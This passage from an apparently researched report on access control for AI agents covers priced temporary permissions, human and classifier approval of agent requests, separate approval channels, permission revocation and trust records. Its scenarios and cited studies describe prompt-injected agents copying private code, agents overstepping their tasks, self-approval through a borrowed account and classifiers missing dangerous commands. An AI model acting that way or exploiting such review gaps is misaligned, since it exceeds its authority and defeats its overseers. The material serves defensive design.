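Each w measures how powerful a borrowed permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. For example, one ceiling forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Here s is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses the third regardless of the budget. Returning a permission doesn't lower s, because the model has already read the data.

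Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that fixes a build in a public repository. The agent has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a way to send data out, which raises the combined charge to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both, the total is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request.

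In a second scenario, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary read access to eight private repositories, but its remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth. The owner then gets one request covering 22 more repositories, which looks odd for a task that only involves summarizing issues. The budget later runs out and the agent loses access to all eight, but it had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy the code. The ceiling prevented the leak because it didn't allow the agent to write to a public repository.

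These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that agents respond sensibly to the prices. The ceiling and the time limits don't depend on that response, so they are the parts most worth adopting now. They work only if every credential comes from the issuer, and a stray token like the one at PocketOS would bypass them. The ceiling can also block legitimate work. An agent that has read a customer's ticket and a confidential incident write-up couldn't create the replica without a special exception from its owner.

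### How well people and classifiers review requests

All these designs send the hardest decisions to a person, and people are often poor reviewers of agents' requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of poor review. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

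The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the human-approval group did better but still approved 40.3% of the prompts in which an agent overstepped its task. Among the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval did.

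Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may therefore consider a few whole plans more carefully than hundreds of single commands, although they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a model that reviews requests in place of the user. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the starting mode on every Claude Code plan with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's version for its coding agent Codex is called Auto-review. The error rates come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its later post and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*:

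| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

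The tests differ too much to rank the two products. Both rarely interrupt ordinary work. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of OpenAI's internal use.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, partly because auto mode did not check some file edits.

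For everyday commands, a classifier is probably a better reviewer than a tired user. But a classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine misses far too many when a command could delete a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". An automatic reviewer doesn't reduce what an approved command can reach, so a company that uses one still needs narrow roles and boundaries.

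### What an approval should show

People review badly partly because approval prompts give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 31 involved a prompt that showed a command without its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command for rebuilding a program. A project file defines what "clean" does, so the prompt would look the same whether the command deletes temporary files or the source code and its history.

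The Caper system runs an agent's command in a container without network access before asking for approval. It records the files the command changed, the credentials it read and the connections it attempted, and gives another model a short report. If that model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the container and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with a harmful action hidden inside a tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of them with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks that used the same command with a harmless tool. These tasks favor Caper because the text of the command never reveals the harm. Its advantage was smaller but still substantial on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with other systems.

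Caper can't try out the creation of a replica, because that happens at the cloud provider and restoring a container wouldn't undo it. For infrastructure, a saved Terraform plan is the nearest equivalent. An approval for the replica should state:

- the exact operation, which is to create one replica
- the target, including the database, the account and the network
- the consequence, which is a second copy of customer data at $2 an hour
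- what the company can undo, since it can delete the replica but can't recall data that someone has already copied

The issuer should write this description from its own records, as Parkinson and colleagues recommend, because an injected instruction can control the agent's own description. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that users need a way to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise Maya might refuse the replica and then get a request to restore a snapshot, which would also copy the data.

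### A channel the agent cannot use

A clear description is of little use if the agent can approve its own request, as Bashi AI's sessions could through the technical lead's account. Mouzouni proposes three conditions for approving high-risk actions. The approval must travel through a channel outside the agent's environment, the agent must not be able to read from or write to that channel, and the person must authenticate separately. Blocking reading matters because an agent that can read a one-time code in Maya's email could enter the code itself.

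For the replica, Maya could confirm the request on her phone with a fingerprint. Mouzouni checked the public documentation of four agent platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS and Google, against these conditions and found that none met all three. Microsoft's came closest to meeting the first because it sent requests by email, but the reply returned to the agent's workflow as readable data.

Asking for a fingerprint before every command would quickly become another habit, so Mouzouni grades the actions:

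| Level | Approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | None | Draft a document |
| Soft approval | The user confirms in the agent's interface | Send an internal message |
| Strong approval | The user confirms through the separate channel | Sign a contract |
| Excluded | The agent cannot ask | Dismiss an employee |

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets coding agents run scientific work on shared computers. It uses a simpler rule, with approval controls for actions that change state. This rule is easy to understand and covers new databases and deletions. But it would be a poor test on its own for the slow report, because reading a confidential write-up can expose customers without changing any state.

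The agent must also be unable to change the approval settings. According to the handbook, Claude Code partly ensures this by ignoring a project's own settings file if the file would turn on auto mode or bypass permission checks. An agent that can edit the project therefore can't use that file to loosen the permissions for its next session.

### Withdrawing a permission

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire, which works even if the company forgets about it. If Maya changes her mind before then, the company can put the credential on a revocation list, which services check before they accept a request. If a service has an old copy of the list, the agent can keep using that service until it gets a new copy or the credential expires.

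Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest limiting how many operations an agent could perform on outdated authority:

operations = requests per second × (credential lifetime + delivery delay)

An agent that makes two requests a second, with a ten-minute credential and a 30-second delay in processing the withdrawal, could make 2 × (600 + 30) = 1,260 requests after its permission is withdrawn. The service should therefore check that the permission is still in force before each destructive operation.

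Cancelling a whole credential can also stop work that should continue. Suppose the development agent and a release agent both delegate to the testing agent, which delegates to a helper:

Maya → development agent → testing agent → helper

Release manager → release agent → testing agent

If Maya's ticket ends, the company should withdraw the link from the development agent to the testing agent. The testing agent and its helper still have valid authority from the release manager. VERA calculates who loses authority when the company removes link e from delegation graph G:

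agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

reach(G) is everyone connected to a trusted starting point, such as Maya, and the backslash means "except". In this case nobody loses authority, because the testing agent and helper have another path, so cancelling everything below the link would wrongly stop both. If the helper belonged to a supplier and had no other path, cancelling only the company's own agents would wrongly leave the helper active.

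Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals from test workflows. Cancelling everything below the link gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling only within one organization gave it in 49.0%. VERA was always right, but only because its own formula defines the right result. The comparison still shows that the simpler methods often fail when agents share helpers.

Withdrawals made at the same time have to be checked together. If the company removes both links to the testing agent, checking each removal separately shows no agent losing authority, because each check still counts the other link. In randomly generated graphs, this mistake left at least one agent wrongly active in about 21% of cases.

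VERA requires only one valid path, so it doesn't suit actions that need two approvals. It also determines whether an agent keeps a permission, but not whether the agent should keep working on Maya's ticket. The testing agent may still run tests for the release manager, but it should stop running Maya's. Each request therefore has to identify its task, and the enforcement point has to check that the task is still open.

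### A cancelled ticket with work still running

Suppose the company decides at 2 p.m. to retire the slow report, and Maya cancels the ticket. The testing agent is still timing queries on the replica. A person has also approved a larger production database for the report, and the deployment pipeline will make that change at 10 p.m.

| Still active | What withdrawing the development agent's credential does | What else the company must do |
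|---|---|---|
| Development agent | Blocks its new requests | End its session |
| Testing agent | Nothing, because it has its own credential | Refuse its calls for this ticket and cancel the running query |
| Database change at 10 p.m. | Nothing, because the pipeline has its own credential | Check the ticket again just before making the change |
| Replica | Nothing | Have the cleanup service delete it |

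*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes version numbers for permissions, which would stop the queued change. Suppose the person approved the change under version 7 of the ticket's permissions, and cancelling the ticket created version 8. At 10 p.m. the pipeline would reject the change because the versions differ, even though the original approval was genuine. Shajari tested this approach with simulated trades, so it is still unproven on real infrastructure.

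The check has to happen as close to the change as possible. If Maya cancels after the pipeline has sent its request, only the cloud provider can stop it. If that request times out, the company should ask the provider what happened before releasing any budget reserved for the change, as Zhou and Zhang recommend. The cleanup service needs authority that outlasts the ticket, so that it can still delete the replica if the ticket is cancelled.

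### Authority that grows with an agent's record

Temporary grants create work for whoever approves them, which is a reason to give a reliable agent more authority permanently. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, notes that an agent with 200 successful sessions has the same credential as a new one. Sato proposes measuring whether an agent judges its own confidence accurately, asks for help at the right times, achieves its goals, avoids decisions it later reverses and adapts after a refusal. The system would then recommend more or less authority, and a person would decide.

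Related proposals would give agents more autonomy in stages (Cloud Security Alliance, *The Agentic Trust Framework*, 2026) or attach a trust score to an agent's identity (Hood, *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, 2026).

A record is useful evidence about common tasks but weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent completes 200 independent, comparable sessions without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is:

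1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

At that rate, 1,000 sessions could produce 15 serious failures. The calculation also assumes that the agent had a chance to fail in every session. If it could delete production data in only four of them, the upper limit on its failure rate in such sessions is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. The other 196 sessions, in which it fixed small bugs, provide little evidence of what it will do when it finds a token that can delete a database.

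The record may also describe a different agent if the model, tools or instructions have changed since. Shajari therefore argues that an agent's authority should shrink as well as grow, and that the agent shouldn't automatically keep it after such a change.

Parkinson and colleagues would make more limited use of the record. If an agent repeatedly borrows the same permission, the system suggests that the agent's owner add it to the baseline. They treat repeated use as evidence that the agent needs the permission, not that it is safe to hold permanently. This is sensible for reversible actions, such as creating small test databases. For copying customer data or deleting backups, the company should keep requiring approval each time, however good the agent's record is.
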